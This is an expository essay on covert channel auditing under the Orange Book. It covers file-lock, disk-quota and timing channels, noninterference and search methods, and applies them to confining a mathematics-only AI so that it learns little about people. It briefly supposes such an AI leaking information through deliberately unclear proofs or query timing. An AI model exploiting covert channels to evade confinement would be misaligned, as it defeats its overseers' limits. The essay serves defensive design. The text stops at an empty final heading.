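# Covert channel auditing in trusted computer systems and its lessons for limiting what a restricted AI learns

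## Covert channels, the Orange Book and AI systems kept ignorant of people

A covert channel is a communication path in a computer that lets a process (a running program) pass information in violation of the system's security policy. The path is usually an ordinary feature that was not designed for sending messages, such as a file lock, a disk quota or the time a program spends on the processor. Research on covert channels began in the 1970s, and much of it concerned American military computers that held secrets at several classification levels. In August 1983 the Defense Department's Computer Security Center published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, nicknamed the Orange Book for the colour of its cover. The Department of Defense (1985) reissued it two years later, with a few changes, as a standard binding on all parts of the department. A manufacturer that wanted one of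 the higher ratings had to search its system for covert channels, estimate how many bits per second each could carry, and account for the ones it left in place.

Several AI safety proposals would confine an AI system to a technical subject such as mathematics and keep it from building up detailed knowledge of people. The system would still get its problems from people, though, and those problems may carry information about their senders. The engineers who worked to the Orange Book had a procedure for finding and measuring similar indirect leaks, and they left records of how it went.

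### Secrets of several grades on one machine

A multilevel system is a computer that holds data of several classifications for users with different clearances. The American classifications, from lowest to highest, are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and anything below Confidential is unofficially called Unclassified. A label can also carry categories, such as one for NATO information, that are not ranked against each other.

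The system labels every file and process, and the Department of Defense set two rules for comparing these labels. A process may read a file only if the process's classification is at least as high as the file's and its categories include all of the file's. It may write to a file only if the file's classification is at least as high as the process's and the file's categories include all of the process's. A Secret process can therefore read Unclassified files but not write to them, and write to Top Secret files but not read them. Data may move to a higher classification, but it may move to a lower one only if someone with the authority to downgrade it does so.

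The ban on writing downwards exists because of Trojan horses, programs with a hidden function besides the useful one. Suppose an analyst with a Secret clearance runs a text editor. The editor runs with her clearance, so it can open any file she can, but nobody has checked every line of its code as the government has vetted her. Without the ban, a hidden routine in the editor could copy her document into an Unclassified file for an accomplice's program to pick up. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), an official handbook for manufacturers and evaluators, treats running such unvetted software safely as one of the main reasons to have a trusted system. Many computers have only discretionary controls, under which the owner of a file decides who else may see it. On those computers, a Trojan horse doesn't need a covert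 channel, because it can share the file in the owner's name.

The two rules stop the direct copy. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula formalized them mathematically in the 1970s, and the Department of Defense cited a demonstration that the rule on writing, the "star property", is enough to keep Trojan horses from compromising information. The demonstration covers the files and other objects that the model labels, but a computer also has a lot of other state that can change.

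In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls that he had just proved that an experimental security kernel at MITRE, a government research contractor, satisfied the Bell–LaPadula model. At a meeting, the kernel's designer, Lee Schiller, then explained how a high-level process could signal to a low-level one by using up the disk quota. The high process reads a secret it is allowed to read, then either fills the disk quota or leaves some room. The low process asks for space, and whether the request succeeds gives it one bit. The secret leaks even though both of the model's rules hold, since the low process never opens a file above its level and the high process never writes to a file below its own.

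### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) described the general problem in civilian terms a decade before the Orange Book. A customer runs someone else's program, called the service, and gives it confidential data to work on. If the service does its job badly, the customer has the wrong output as evidence, but if it passes the data to its owner, there will generally be no sign. The confinement problem is how to run such a program so that it cannot transmit information to anyone except its caller.

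Lampson listed seven ways the service could leak data to its owner. Some are obvious, such as writing the data into a file in the owner's directory. One of the subtler ones, which he credited to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories, uses file locks. Some systems prevent a program from writing to a file while another has it open for reading. The service can therefore signal a 1 by opening a file for reading or a 0 by leaving it closed, and the owner's program can detect which by trying to open the same file for writing. The file's contents never change, and the service needs only permission to read a file that its owner can write.

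Three such files can form a transmission line, with one carrying the data and two synchronizing the programs. To send a 1, the service opens the data file and then opens the second file to signal that a bit is ready. The owner's program, which has been testing the second file, finds it open, tests the data file, records a 1, and opens the third file to acknowledge the bit. The service then closes the second file, the owner's program closes the third, and the service can send the next bit.

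Lampson's first remedy was total isolation, in which a confined program may call no other program. He thought this would be sufficient but quite impractical, because even a harmless-looking request to the operating system can leak information. In his more workable version, the customer dictates everything the service can send along any path leading out, including its effect on the machine's load. The operating system enforces this, if necessary by slowing the service down or generating spurious disk activity. This requires a complete list of the paths, and Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. He also warned that enforcement might be inefficient. For customers who could accept some leakage, he mentioned the less demanding alternative of bounding the channels' capacity. Capacity is the highest rate at which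 a channel can carry information without error; the Orange Book literature calls it bandwidth. The Defense Department's approach ten years later was largely to bound capacity.

### Storage channels and timing channels

Lampson used the word "covert" only for paths never intended to carry information, such as system load, and classed storage separately. Usage has since widened, as Millen notes, and the Orange Book definition covers both storage and timing channels.

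In a storage channel, one process changes a stored value, directly or indirectly, and another reads it. The National Computer Security Center gives an example from UNIX-like systems, in which a directory has a higher classification than the directory that contains it. Deleting the inner directory counts as a change to the outer one, so a low process may attempt it, but UNIX refuses to delete a directory that is not empty. To send a 1, a high process puts a file in the inner directory, and the low process gets an error when it tries to delete the directory. To send a 0, the high process removes the file and the deletion succeeds. The two processes can use a directory that no other user can interfere with, so every bit arrives correctly.

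UNIX's refusal to delete a non-empty directory is a convention that existing programs may rely on, not a programming mistake. Multics, an older operating system, allowed such deletions and so did not have this channel, but making UNIX do the same would have changed its behavior for every user.

In a timing channel, one process changes how long something takes and another measures the delay. Programs on a single processor take turns, in slices that typically last between 50 and 1,000 milliseconds. Suppose the sender and receiver are programmed with the same series of moments. At each one, the sender runs if the next bit is 1 and suspends itself if the bit is 0. The receiver tries to run at the same moments, checks the clock, and reads a delay as 1. Other programs take turns too, so the receiver will sometimes be delayed for reasons unrelated to the message. An error-correcting code can repair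 the resulting errors, but it lowers the transmission rate. Adding a second processor does not do much to stop the channel either. The sender and receiver can then run at once, but they still share the path to memory, and each slows the other down by using it.

The National Computer Security Center conceded that storage and timing channels have no fundamental difference in theory, and kept the distinction only to stay consistent with the Orange Book. A designer can turn many storage channels into timing channels by replacing their synchronising signals with a clock.

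Exploiting any of these paths takes a lot of work. Someone has to plant the Trojan horse, which must then find the data, encode it and send it slowly while an accomplice's program runs at a lower level, all without raising an alarm. According to Millen, nobody answered the question of whether a malicious party had ever tried it for many years, until Bob Morris, a former chief scientist of the National Computer Security Center, said "Yes" at a workshop. His one-word answer doesn't indicate how often it has happened.

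### What developers, evaluators and accreditors had to do

The Orange Book sorts systems into four divisions, from D at the bottom to A at the top, and splits C and B into numbered classes. Covert channel requirements began at class B2, where developers had to analyse the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that enforce the security policy. Higher classes required more of them.

| Class | Channels the developer must search for | Main duties about covert channels that begin at this class |
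|---|---|---|
| B2 | Storage channels | Measure or estimate the maximum rate of each channel; make the system able to record events that could exploit a storage channel; test any measures that slow channels down |
| B3 | Storage and timing channels | Extend the search and the estimates to timing channels |
| A1 | Storage and timing channels | Use formal methods in the analysis; justify every known channel that remains |

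"Formal methods" here means mathematical analysis of a precise specification of the system. Even at A1, the Department of Defense let developers use informal techniques to look for timing channels. It listed a fuller treatment of these channels among future improvements, most of which were beyond the technology of the day.

The classes required developers to make a "thorough search" for covert channels, give bandwidth figures and document the results, but not to remove every channel. From B2 on, the documentation had to set out the trade-offs in restricting the channels, because a measure that slows a covert channel often slows the machine for legitimate users too. A separate guideline suggested treating bandwidths above 100 bits per second as high and those below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings.

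The developer searched for covert channels and measured them. The National Computer Security Center advised developers to use a search method that independent evaluators could apply to the same material with the same results, since otherwise the evidence would lack credibility. A team from the Center then evaluated the finished product, with access to its source code and design documents. The team also tested the product's security in general. For a division B system, it had to devise at least fifteen tests of its own for getting round the protections, and testing lasted two to four months. Division A required at least twenty-five such tests over three to six months. The Center then published a report and a rating.

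Even after a system received a rating, an official called an accreditor had to approve each installation before it could hold secrets. The accreditor could take into account what data the installation would hold and who would use it. The National Computer Security Center wanted accreditors to set the tolerable leak rates as well, because the harm a given rate can do depends on the site, and a manufacturer selling the same operating system to many customers could not know what that harm would be.

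### An AI that knows little about people

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a proposal called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal computation, to check that it considers nothing outside those subjects. The main attraction is that a model without a detailed picture of human behaviour should be much less able to trick people. Hubinger adds that modelling an agent such as a human may make the model more inclined to act as an agent itself, and cites Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant's essay "Thoughts on Human Models" for a fuller case. Inspection may also get easier, because any reasoning about people is out of place in a model that is supposed to do mathematics. If a model regularly reasons about people for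 legitimate purposes, an overseer will struggle to tell when it starts reasoning about how to manipulate them.

The main doubt is whether an AI kept ignorant of people would be useful enough, since much of what people want from AI involves people. Hubinger points out that a STEM AI could not help align later AI systems with human wishes, though he thinks advances in areas like protein folding might be worth having on their own. A strict ban on models of humans would also rule out some of the closer forms of supervision, because humans who grade a model's reasoning step by step teach it something about themselves. Confining a model to permitted subjects is not quite enough by itself either, because a model that reasons only about those subjects could still create another model that reasons about other things.

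Milder versions of the idea appear in recent work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes limiting a system's generality among the ways to avoid hazardous capabilities. Its examples include a system with high intelligence in the narrow domain of protein folding, and its techniques include machine unlearning, which suppresses unwanted knowledge in a trained model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) covers safety cases, the structured arguments a developer uses to try to show that a system is safe. One type of claim it describes is "knowledge-limited", meaning that a model cannot access or infer information beyond its authorised domain.

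Developers can filter an AI's training data, but preventing it from inferring facts about people is harder, because it can draw inferences from whatever it receives afterwards. A restricted AI here means a system that its developers confine to mathematics and want to keep without detailed knowledge of people. Such a system might prove theorems on request and receive no names or biographies, but people still choose the theorems, word them and send them at particular times. The choice of theorems shows what somebody is working on. Notation and the style of the definitions may hint at where the author trained. A daily eight-hour gap in requests suggests a time zone, and a reworded version of a statement already proved suggests that the sender was not satisfied with the first proof.

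In Orange Book terms, the facts about people are the high data and the AI is the low process. The timing of requests resembles the processor example, except that nobody is trying to send anything. The text of a request is an overt channel, a path meant for communication, but it carries facts about its author as well as the mathematics. Lampson described a similar case, in which the owner of a service has to receive a copy of the customer's bill and the service can encode the customer's data in it. He wrote that restricting the form of bills could cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that getting it to zero would take "more far-reaching measures". A theorem prover has to be given theorems, so its developers can probably hope for no better than a small and known leak. The developers of multilevel systems were in much the same position. They defined the forbidden flow, searched for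 channels, estimated their capacity, set a limit, restricted the channels that exceeded it, audited the rest, and tested again when the system changed. Can the same routine limit what a restricted AI learns about its users?

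## Deciding which flows of information are forbidden

Whether a path is a covert channel depends on what the security policy forbids, so a developer needs a written policy before starting the search. The National Computer Security Center made this point by reviewing the definitions then in use. Lampson's depended on the channel's intended use. Three later definitions describe the mechanism instead, such as the use of "entities not normally viewed as data objects". The Center added a fifth, which compares the working system with a model of its policy. If the model forbids all communication between two parties, any way for the corresponding programs to communicate in the real system is a covert channel.

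### One flow under two policies

The Center's example uses two policies. A separation model forbids any flow between two programs. A multilevel model lets one program send messages to another if the receiver's level is at least as high as the sender's. Suppose an Unclassified program can signal to a Secret one by filling up a shared disk. This is a covert channel under the separation model, and the developer has to deal with it. It is harmless under the multilevel model because the Unclassified program could have sent the same message openly. A signal from the Secret program to the Unclassified one breaks both policies.

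Relaxing the policy can therefore shorten the list of covert channels, though the Center warned that some will remain under any policy of this kind. In *Covert Channel Capacity*, Millen's mathematical definition of a channel also depends on policy. He defined the channel by both a machine and a "compromise policy", which specifies the flows that count as leaks.

The separation model would be useless for a restricted AI, because it would stop the AI from giving anyone its proofs. The multilevel model fits better, with the AI at the low level and people at the high one, so that proofs may go up to people but facts about people may not come down. The developers still have to decide which facts about people to forbid. A policy that protects only the identities of individual users would let the AI learn a lot about how mathematicians in general think, and general knowledge of human behaviour is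 what worried Hubinger in the STEM AI proposal. A policy that forbids general knowledge of people would turn many more inputs into covert channels, including notation that all mathematicians share.

They also have to decide whose information the policy covers. The Center left out channels that only administrators or operators could exploit with privileged software, reasoning that such people must be trusted anyway and have easier ways to disclose secrets. That exemption doesn't suit a restricted AI, because its operators, even if they are loyal, are among the people it is supposed to know little about, and they probably supply most of its input.

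### Illicit inputs

Besides secrecy policies, which stop information from getting out, a system can have integrity policies, which stop untrustworthy information from getting in. Integrity levels rank how far a system's owners trust its data and programs. A trusted program may send data to a less trusted one but not receive data from it. In *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, Proctor and Neumann (1992) describe integrity levels as the duals of confidentiality levels and note that a covert channel can breach either kind of policy. The Center likewise wanted developers to apply covert channel analysis to both.

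Its example is a program for paying bills. A clerk logs in at a high integrity level and starts an accounts payable program, which prints payees' names on signed cheque paper. The system trusts the clerk at that level, so it runs the program and the printer there too. But nobody has verified the program's code, which contains a Trojan horse. The Trojan horse sends a message to an accomplice's process at a lower integrity level, which the policy allows. The policy forbids that process from replying openly, but the message cues it to signal back through a covert channel, for instance by filling and emptying a shared table. The Trojan horse reads the signals as instructions, and the program prints a cheque that the company has no reason to pay. The harm comes from the information the program received, even though no secret has leaked.

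A restricted AI can be described by either a secrecy policy or an integrity policy. The multilevel model above, with people high and the AI low, is a secrecy policy. Under an integrity policy, the AI is the component that needs protection, like the cheque program, and facts about people are the unwanted input. Both policies forbid information to flow from people to the AI, and both allow the AI to send out proofs. However, the secrecy policy is breached as soon as the AI receives something from which it could work out a protected fact, while the integrity policy is breached if the information can affect what the AI does.

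The secrecy version is easier to audit, because an auditor can look at the inputs without knowing how the AI uses them. The integrity version is closer to the original worry that knowledge of people will change the AI's behaviour. The cheque example also has the suspect code at the receiving end, where the AI is. It shows that a permitted outgoing message can help start a forbidden incoming flow. For example, an AI could put an unclear step in a proof, and the reader's question about it would show the AI what she does and doesn't know.

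### Noninterference

The strictest way to forbid a flow is to require noninterference, a property that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. Roughly, one party's inputs must make no difference to anything another party observes. The National Computer Security Center gives the definition for two user processes, X and Y, on a system that starts in a fixed state and takes inputs one at a time:

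- w is any sequence of inputs that ends with an input from Y.
- Y(w) is the output that Y gets in response to that last input.
- w/X is the sequence that remains after deleting all of X's inputs from w.

X is noninterfering with Y if, for every possible w,

Y(w) = Y(w/X).

The disk quota channel fails this test. Let w be the sequence in which X fills the disk and then Y asks for space. Y(w) is a refusal. Without X's input, Y's request succeeds, so the two outputs differ and X can signal to Y. Because the equation has to hold for sequences of every length, it also rules out a system that stores X's input and reveals it to Y much later. A multilevel policy requires that no process interfere with any process that is not at its own level or higher.

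The definition of noninterference does not mention anyone's intentions. *Covert channel detection using Information Theory* (2010) treats this as a shortcoming, because the usual notion of interference does not distinguish the deliberate flow of a covert channel from other flows. It is an advantage when the senders are people who reveal something about themselves by accident. However, a proof of noninterference covers only what it defines as an output, so a proof that leaves out the clock will miss timing channels. According to *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), the information-flow proofs for seL4, a small operating system kernel, rule out leaks through storage channels but do not address timing.

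A useful AI can't satisfy the equation with respect to its operators. Let X be a mathematician and Y a theorem prover that takes its next problem from a queue. When she submits a theorem, the prover receives it, but if we delete her input, the queue is empty. Any change that made the two cases identical would also prevent her from getting the theorem proved. The developers could instead give the prover a list fixed in advance, such as every statement in some formal language in order of length, but hardly any of those statements would interest anyone.

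Ordinary software has the same difficulty. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, call noninterference "too strong" in practice, because real systems release some sensitive information as part of their normal function. An attacker learns even from a failed login that one guess at the password was wrong.

### Permitting the theorem and nothing else

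A weaker policy names the information that may pass and forbids the rest. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, express such policies by grouping secrets that an observer must not be able to tell apart. Suppose the secret is a whole number and the policy releases only whether it is odd or even. The observer must see the same output for 4 as for 10, but may see a different one for 7. Noninterference is the special case in which every number must give the same output.

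For a theorem prover, the policy could release only the formal statement of the theorem. Let p and q be two situations, each covering who the user is, when she writes and how she words her request. Let T be the formal statement she wants proved and O everything the prover observes. The policy is then

if T(p) = T(q), then O(p) = O(q).

This rule forbids conveying a time stamp or a user's habit of calling her mathematical groups G or H, but it permits the theorem itself, however much the theorem reveals. For example, if only one research team works on a question, a request to prove the question's main conjecture points to that team, and the policy still permits it.

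Research on declassification, the deliberate release of secret data, has identified other gaps that would matter here. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a policy that lets a shop's system release at most four digits of a credit card number per purchase. If the policy doesn't fix which digits, an attacker can request a different four each time and learn all sixteen after four purchases. A policy that limits what an AI learns from each query but not from all queries together would have the same flaw. They also propose a principle called non-occlusion, which requires that permitted releases not hide other leaks. So the developers can't excuse a revealing time stamp by saying that the prover was going to see the query anyway.

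Myers and colleagues add a condition called robustness, which requires that an attacker not be able to influence what the system releases or whether it releases anything. When a system meets this condition, an attacker who can interfere with it learns no more than one who only watches. An AI doesn't meet the condition if it can ask its users questions, or prompt them to ask questions by giving an unclear proof. Its developers could forbid clarifying questions, which would make it somewhat less useful, but every proof it returns may still affect what people ask next.

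### People who leak without meaning to

Engineers who analysed multilevel systems mostly assumed that covert channels had a deliberate sender. In *Covert Channel Analysis*, a bulletin for Multics developers, Loepere (1984) reasoned that ordinary files need protection even against accidents, because a user can leave one where the wrong person will read it, whereas a covert channel needs one process to transmit and another to listen, which is unlikely to happen by chance. He therefore saw Trojan horses as the main danger. Proctor and Neumann noted some exceptions, such as channels that show how busy the system is at each level, which a malicious user can exploit without a Trojan horse. The times at which mathematicians submit their problems to a restricted AI are a similar channel, because the AI could learn from them without anyone sending information on purpose.

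Later researchers call a leak without a deliberate sender a side channel. *Time Protection* (2018) describes the sender in a side channel as "unwitting", a victim whose normal operation leaks information to an attacker. *Your Processor Leaks Information* (2016) explains that a covert channel's capacity is an upper bound on the capacity of a side channel that uses the same mechanism. Covert channels tend to be much faster because a colluding sender can make better use of the hardware.

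The bound holds because of how capacity is defined. Let U be a fact about a person, X her behaviour and Y what the AI observes. The AI learns about U only through X, so it can't learn more about the fact than it learns about the behaviour. Write I(U;Y) for the average number of bits that Y gives about U, and C for the capacity. Then

I(U;Y) ≤ I(X;Y) ≤ C.

The last step follows because C is the largest value of I(X;Y) over all the patterns of behaviour a colluding sender could choose. A person's ordinary habits are one of those patterns, so they can't reveal more than C.

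Someone who isn't trying to leak information may reveal much less than a channel's capacity. Suppose an AI can see in which of eight half-hour slots a daily request arrives. A colluding sender who picks the slot freely can send log₂ 8 = 3 bits a day. Now suppose the developers want to hide whether the mathematician sending the requests is an early riser, and the odds are initially even. Early risers submit in the first four slots on three days out of four, late risers on one day out of four, and the exact slot within each half gives no further clue. A single arrival time then reveals about 0.19 bits about whether the mathematician is an early riser, roughly a sixteenth of the capacity. Over ten days a colluding sender could transmit 30 bits, but the mathematician's habits can reveal at most one bit about this question because its answer is yes or no.

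Developers who rely on capacity may therefore spend a lot of effort on a channel that leaks very little. But the limit of 3 bits a day applies to everything the arrival slot can reveal, including facts that nobody thought to protect. It also covers deliberate senders, such as another AI system that writes the AI's queries or a user who wants to inform the AI.

The bound limits average information, and it can mislead when the channel is noisy and the receiver only wants to make a good guess. Capacity describes what can be sent to a receiver who wants the whole message without errors, but a guesser benefits from part of it. *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric* (Wu, Wagner and Suh, 2020) illustrates this with a channel that carries one bit and sometimes flips it. If it flips the bit a quarter of the time, its capacity is about 0.19 bits. A receiver who could guess the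 bit correctly half the time without the channel can guess it three-quarters of the time with it. Wu and colleagues measure this gain by the logarithm of the ratio between the two success rates. Here that is log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits, which is about three times the capacity.

Their preferred measure, maximal leakage, is the largest such gain for any secret the behaviour could depend on. They found that conventional measures also understated the gain in a practical case, timing how long a computer takes to decrypt RSA messages. Capacity and maximal leakage are equal in a channel without noise, so the eight arrival slots carry 3 bits by either measure. The two can differ when there is noise, so developers who add noise to an AI's inputs should check both.

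### What the query itself gives away

Most of what a restricted AI could learn about people would probably come from the text of their queries. A user who mentions that she needs a lemma for her thesis by Friday has told the AI that she is a student with a deadline. The Orange Book's covert channel rules don't limit overt channels like this one. Multilevel systems controlled those with labels, and the covert channel rules didn't limit how much information a document could contain once an authorized person had downgraded it. Every query to a restricted AI is a downgrade in this sense, because the user releases information to a system that is otherwise kept from it.

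The closest precedent is in Lampson's 1973 note. His masking rule lets the customer dictate everything the service sends out, even through the "legitimate" channels that the service needs for its work, such as the bill. The service can't hide data in the bill because it doesn't write it. Lampson admitted that letting customers determine their own bills seems absurd, but the service can refuse the job, just as a supplier can refuse a purchase order. The supplier publishes specifications from which the customer can work out the bill, or a trusted intermediary can compute it automatically.

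Lampson's customer masks the output of a program she distrusts, whereas the developers of a restricted AI would need to mask its input, which comes from people they may trust completely. An intermediary program could extract the formal statement from a request, rename the variables by a fixed rule and pass the result on at a fixed time. Two users who submitted the same formal statement would then look the same to the AI, as the policy above requires.

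This works less well for theorems. A published rule can determine the correct amount of a bill, but no rule determines which theorem a mathematician should want proved. She also chooses how general to make it and which definitions to use, and a long statement can carry far more than the few bits or tens of bits that Lampson expected to remain in a bill. The intermediary can remove some of this variation by rewriting equivalent statements in a standard form, but not all of it, because no program can recognize every pair of equivalent statements in a reasonably expressive formal language. The choice of theorem and part of its form will still reach the AI, and the developers will have to estimate how much information these reveal.

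## Searching for the channels

Once a developer has a written policy, they can start listing the paths that break it. The National Computer Security Center described each path as a variable inside the trusted computing base, an operation that lets a sender change the variable, and an operation that lets a receiver detect the change. In the disk quota channel, for example, the variable is the amount of free space. Most such variables in UNIX have about ten to forty operations that can change or reveal them, so a thorough search must cover many combinations. The search should also show where in the code the developer could later insert a delay or an audit record.

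How much a search finds depends on what the searcher reads. Every finished system has reference manuals, but they describe it only from the outside and may come too late for the designers to rework the part that leaks. A top-level specification, which sets out what each operation does, usually has more detail and exists early enough to change the design. The source code has the most detail, but analysing it takes much skilled labour.

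### Following information through a program

Syntactic information-flow analysis, which Dorothy Denning and Millen developed in the 1970s, goes through a specification or program one statement at a time. The statement "a := b" copies b into a, so information flows from b to a. The policy allows this only if a's security level is at least as high as b's, which gives the flow formula

level(a) ≥ level(b).

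Conditional statements also carry information that they don't copy. Take "if v = k then w := b else w := c", and suppose that b is 0 and c is 1. Anyone who sees w afterwards knows whether v was equal to k, although no part of v has moved into w. The statement therefore needs three formulas:

level(w) ≥ level(v), level(w) ≥ level(b), level(w) ≥ level(c).

A software tool generates the formulas for every statement along a path, joins them and passes them to a theorem prover. If the prover succeeds, none of the flows that the tool can detect breaks the policy. An unproved formula does not necessarily mean a violation, so an analyst still has to find out whether the flow is illegal when the program runs and, if it is, whether two processes could use it to communicate.

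Many of the warnings are false because the method assumes that every variable has a fixed security level. A file has one, but an internal variable such as the count of free disk blocks serves processes at all levels. The National Computer Security Center gives an example from Secure Xenix, IBM's secure version of a Microsoft UNIX system. When a program calls msgget to obtain a message queue, information flows through a variable that describes the queue. The levels involved depend on the caller, so the prover can't prove the formula. However, the code first checks that the caller has the right to use the queue, and these checks prevent every illegal flow.

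In the analysis of SCOMP, a secure Honeywell system, a flow tool left 68 formulas unproved, but only 14 of them corresponded to flows that caused covert channels. Another tool, Ina Flow, flagged 117 illegal flows in a twenty-line program written in the specification language Ina Jo, and all but one were false alarms. An analyst can work through 54 false alarms for a whole operating system, but at Ina Flow's rate a sizeable project would produce too many to check. Neither result shows how many real channels the tools missed, since nobody had a complete list of them.

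Another problem was that the tools analysed formal specifications, which Millen says "no real programmer liked to write", so developers used the tools only a few times. One of the longer-lived was a tool for the specification language Gypsy. McHugh (2001), in *An Information Flow Tool for Gypsy*, recounts that its designers proposed it in 1985 and that two versions were used on several multilevel projects, including the design of a windowing system.

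### The shared resource matrix

In *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983), Kemmerer proposed a method that does not need a formal specification. He demonstrated it on an English description, a formal specification and program code for the same small system. The analyst draws up a table with a column for each operation and a row for each attribute of a shared resource. An R in a cell means the operation reads the attribute, and an M means the operation modifies it.

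Three operations from Kemmerer's example are enough to show how the method works:

- Open File adds the calling process to the file's in-use set, the list of processes that have it open for reading. It works only if the process may read the file and nobody has locked it.
- Lock File locks the file for writing. It works only if the process may write to the file, nobody has locked it already and the in-use set is empty.
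- File Locked tells a process that may write to the file whether the file is locked.

If the conditions for Open File or Lock File don't hold, the operation has no effect. The matrix below covers three of the file's attributes.

| Attribute | Open File | Lock File | File Locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security classes | R | R | R |
| In-use set | R, M | R | R (added in the next step) |
| Locked | R | R, M | R |

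The analyst then takes the transitive closure of the table, which adds indirect reads. File Locked reads the Locked attribute, which Lock File modifies depending on the in-use set. The answer from File Locked can therefore reveal something about the in-use set, so the analyst adds an R to the cell for File Locked and the in-use set. The analyst repeats this for every R in the table until there is nothing left to add, which in this example takes only one addition.

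None of these operations modifies the security classes, so the row for those classes can't contain a channel. For the other two rows, the analyst pairs each operation that modifies the attribute with each one that reads it, and gives each pair one of four labels. The labels below assume the Orange Book rules for reading and writing.

| Sender's action | Receiver's action | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
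| Lock File changes Locked | Open File | Legal | The sender can write to the file and the receiver can read it, so the receiver's level is at least as high as the sender's |
| Lock File changes Locked | File Locked, called by the same process | Self | The process learns only what it did itself |
| Open File changes the in-use set | Lock File alone | Useless | Lock File gives its caller no answer |
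| Open File changes the in-use set | Lock File, then File Locked | Potential | The sender only has to be able to read the file, so its level may be higher than the receiver's |
| Lock File changes Locked | File Locked, called by another process | Potential | Both need only permission to write, which a low process can have for a high file |

Finally, the analyst looks for a way to use each potential channel. Suppose the file is Unclassified. To send a 1, a Secret process opens it for reading, which the policy allows. An Unclassified process then tries to lock the file and calls File Locked, which returns "no" because the file was in use. To send a 0, the Secret process leaves the file alone, so the lock succeeds and File Locked returns "yes". The two processes then close or unlock the file and start again. This is essentially the file-lock channel that Lampson credited to Fraser, and it depends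 on the one R that the closure added. Without that entry, the row for the in-use set would show only operations that read the set but return nothing directly to their callers.

Kemmerer promised only that the method would increase confidence in the search, not that it would find every channel. He acknowledged that finding a way to use a channel "requires imagination and insight into the system being analyzed". His criteria still save work, because an analyst can discard any attribute that the sender can't change or the receiver can't detect.

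According to Millen, people preferred the matrix to the flow tools because they could fill it in from just a summary of the system's commands, though he adds that this was not recommended. This shortcut can miss a lot. The National Computer Security Center built a matrix for three file system variables from the Xenix reference manuals, then compared it with an automated analysis of the Secure Xenix source code. The manuals omitted about half of the relevant operations for a variable called "mode" and a third of those for "file_table". Even for the operations the manuals did reveal, more than half of the entries lacked an R or an M.

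The comparison is a rare measurement of what a search missed, rather than of how many false alarms it raised. But it covers only three variables, and the Center noted that other manuals would give different results. Some of the gap may also come from code that IBM added to make Xenix secure. A missing operation can matter even when the variable is on the list, because developers are supposed to estimate a channel's speed from the fastest operations that can use it.

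### Trying to prove that nothing leaks

An analyst can also try to prove noninterference, the requirement that deleting one process's inputs never changes what another observes. The requirement covers input sequences of every length, so an analyst can't check them one by one. In 1984 Goguen and Meseguer proved an "unwinding theorem" that reduces the problem to single steps. Two states of the system are Y-equivalent if process Y can never tell them apart, whatever inputs come next. The theorem states that process X is noninterfering with Y if and only if every input from X leaves the system in a state that is Y-equivalent to the one before.

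To apply the theorem to a multilevel system, the analyst gives each variable a security level and treats variables above Y's level as invisible to Y. Two states count as equivalent if they agree on all the visible variables. The analyst then has to prove that:

- invisible variables never affect visible ones;
- the answers Y receives depend only on visible variables; and
- no input from a higher-level process changes a visible variable.

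The file lock shows how a proof fails. Let Y be the Unclassified process. If the analyst labels the in-use set Secret, the first condition fails because Y can't see the set, yet the set determines whether Y's lock succeeds and so affects the Locked attribute. Labelling Locked as Secret too breaks the second condition, because File Locked would then return a result to Y that depends on an invisible variable. If the analyst labels the in-use set Unclassified instead, the Secret process breaks the third condition by opening the file. No choice of labels works, so the analyst learns that there is a leak without working out how to exploit it.

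A proof can also fail because the analyst chose a poor view, meaning the part of the state treated as visible to Y. Millen recalls that analysts who couldn't find the best view ended up with false flows again. The National Computer Security Center called the method "optimistic" because it tries to prove there is no interference. It therefore works better for trusted processes that the designers have isolated from each other than for an operating system kernel, where many operations share variables. The Center also thought the method might be impractical to apply by hand to a system of significant size, and in 1993 there were no automated tools for systems that large.

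Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987), in *An Experience Using Two Covert Channel Analysis Techniques on a Real System*, applied the shared resource matrix and a version of noninterference to the same design, a high-level Gypsy model of Honeywell's Secure Ada Target. They compared the strengths and weaknesses of the two methods and drew up criteria for an ideal tool, so presumably neither method met all of their needs. According to the National Computer Security Center, they also discuss what follows when a real operating system does not quite attain noninterference. The analyst must then judge leaks one at a time, much as with the matrix. Because the team analysed a design, neither method could have found a channel that programmers introduced later in the code.

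### Reading the source code

The analysts of Secure Xenix went through its source code to work out which internal variables each operation could change or reveal, including cases where two names referred to the same piece of memory. Then they traced how information from those variables could reach the caller. They applied the security rules last, when they could tell which files and other labelled objects lay at each end of a flow. This order avoids false alarms like the one for msgget, since the analyst no longer has to guess a fixed level for an internal variable. The analysis took two programmer-years by hand.

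Part of this work can be automated. In *Formal Methods and Automated Tool for Timing-Channel Identification in TCB Source Code*, He and Gligor (1992) describe a tool they had successfully applied to Secure Xenix. It translates each statement of a C program into information flows, joins these into longer flows between operations, and compares the results with the security rules as implemented in the system's code. They report that it finds all the potential storage channels in the source code and, unlike earlier tools, produces no false illegal flows.

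Some of the potential channels it lists still can't carry a message. In UNIX, for instance, the read and write operations call the same internal function, with a setting that selects between them. Some flows through that function occur only during writing, so a process that calls the read operation can't use them. Similarly, the fork operation, which creates a new process, changes a count in the system's table of open files but doesn't take up an entry. A sender therefore can't use fork to signal that the table is full, though it can use the operations that create or open files.

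A person has to make these final judgements. He and Gligor point out that deciding which flows can really occur is as hard as the halting problem, which is deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. No program can solve that problem in general. The National Computer Security Center did not consider this manual step a heavy burden, because there are typically several orders of magnitude fewer potential channels than flows the tool starts with.

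### What the searches missed

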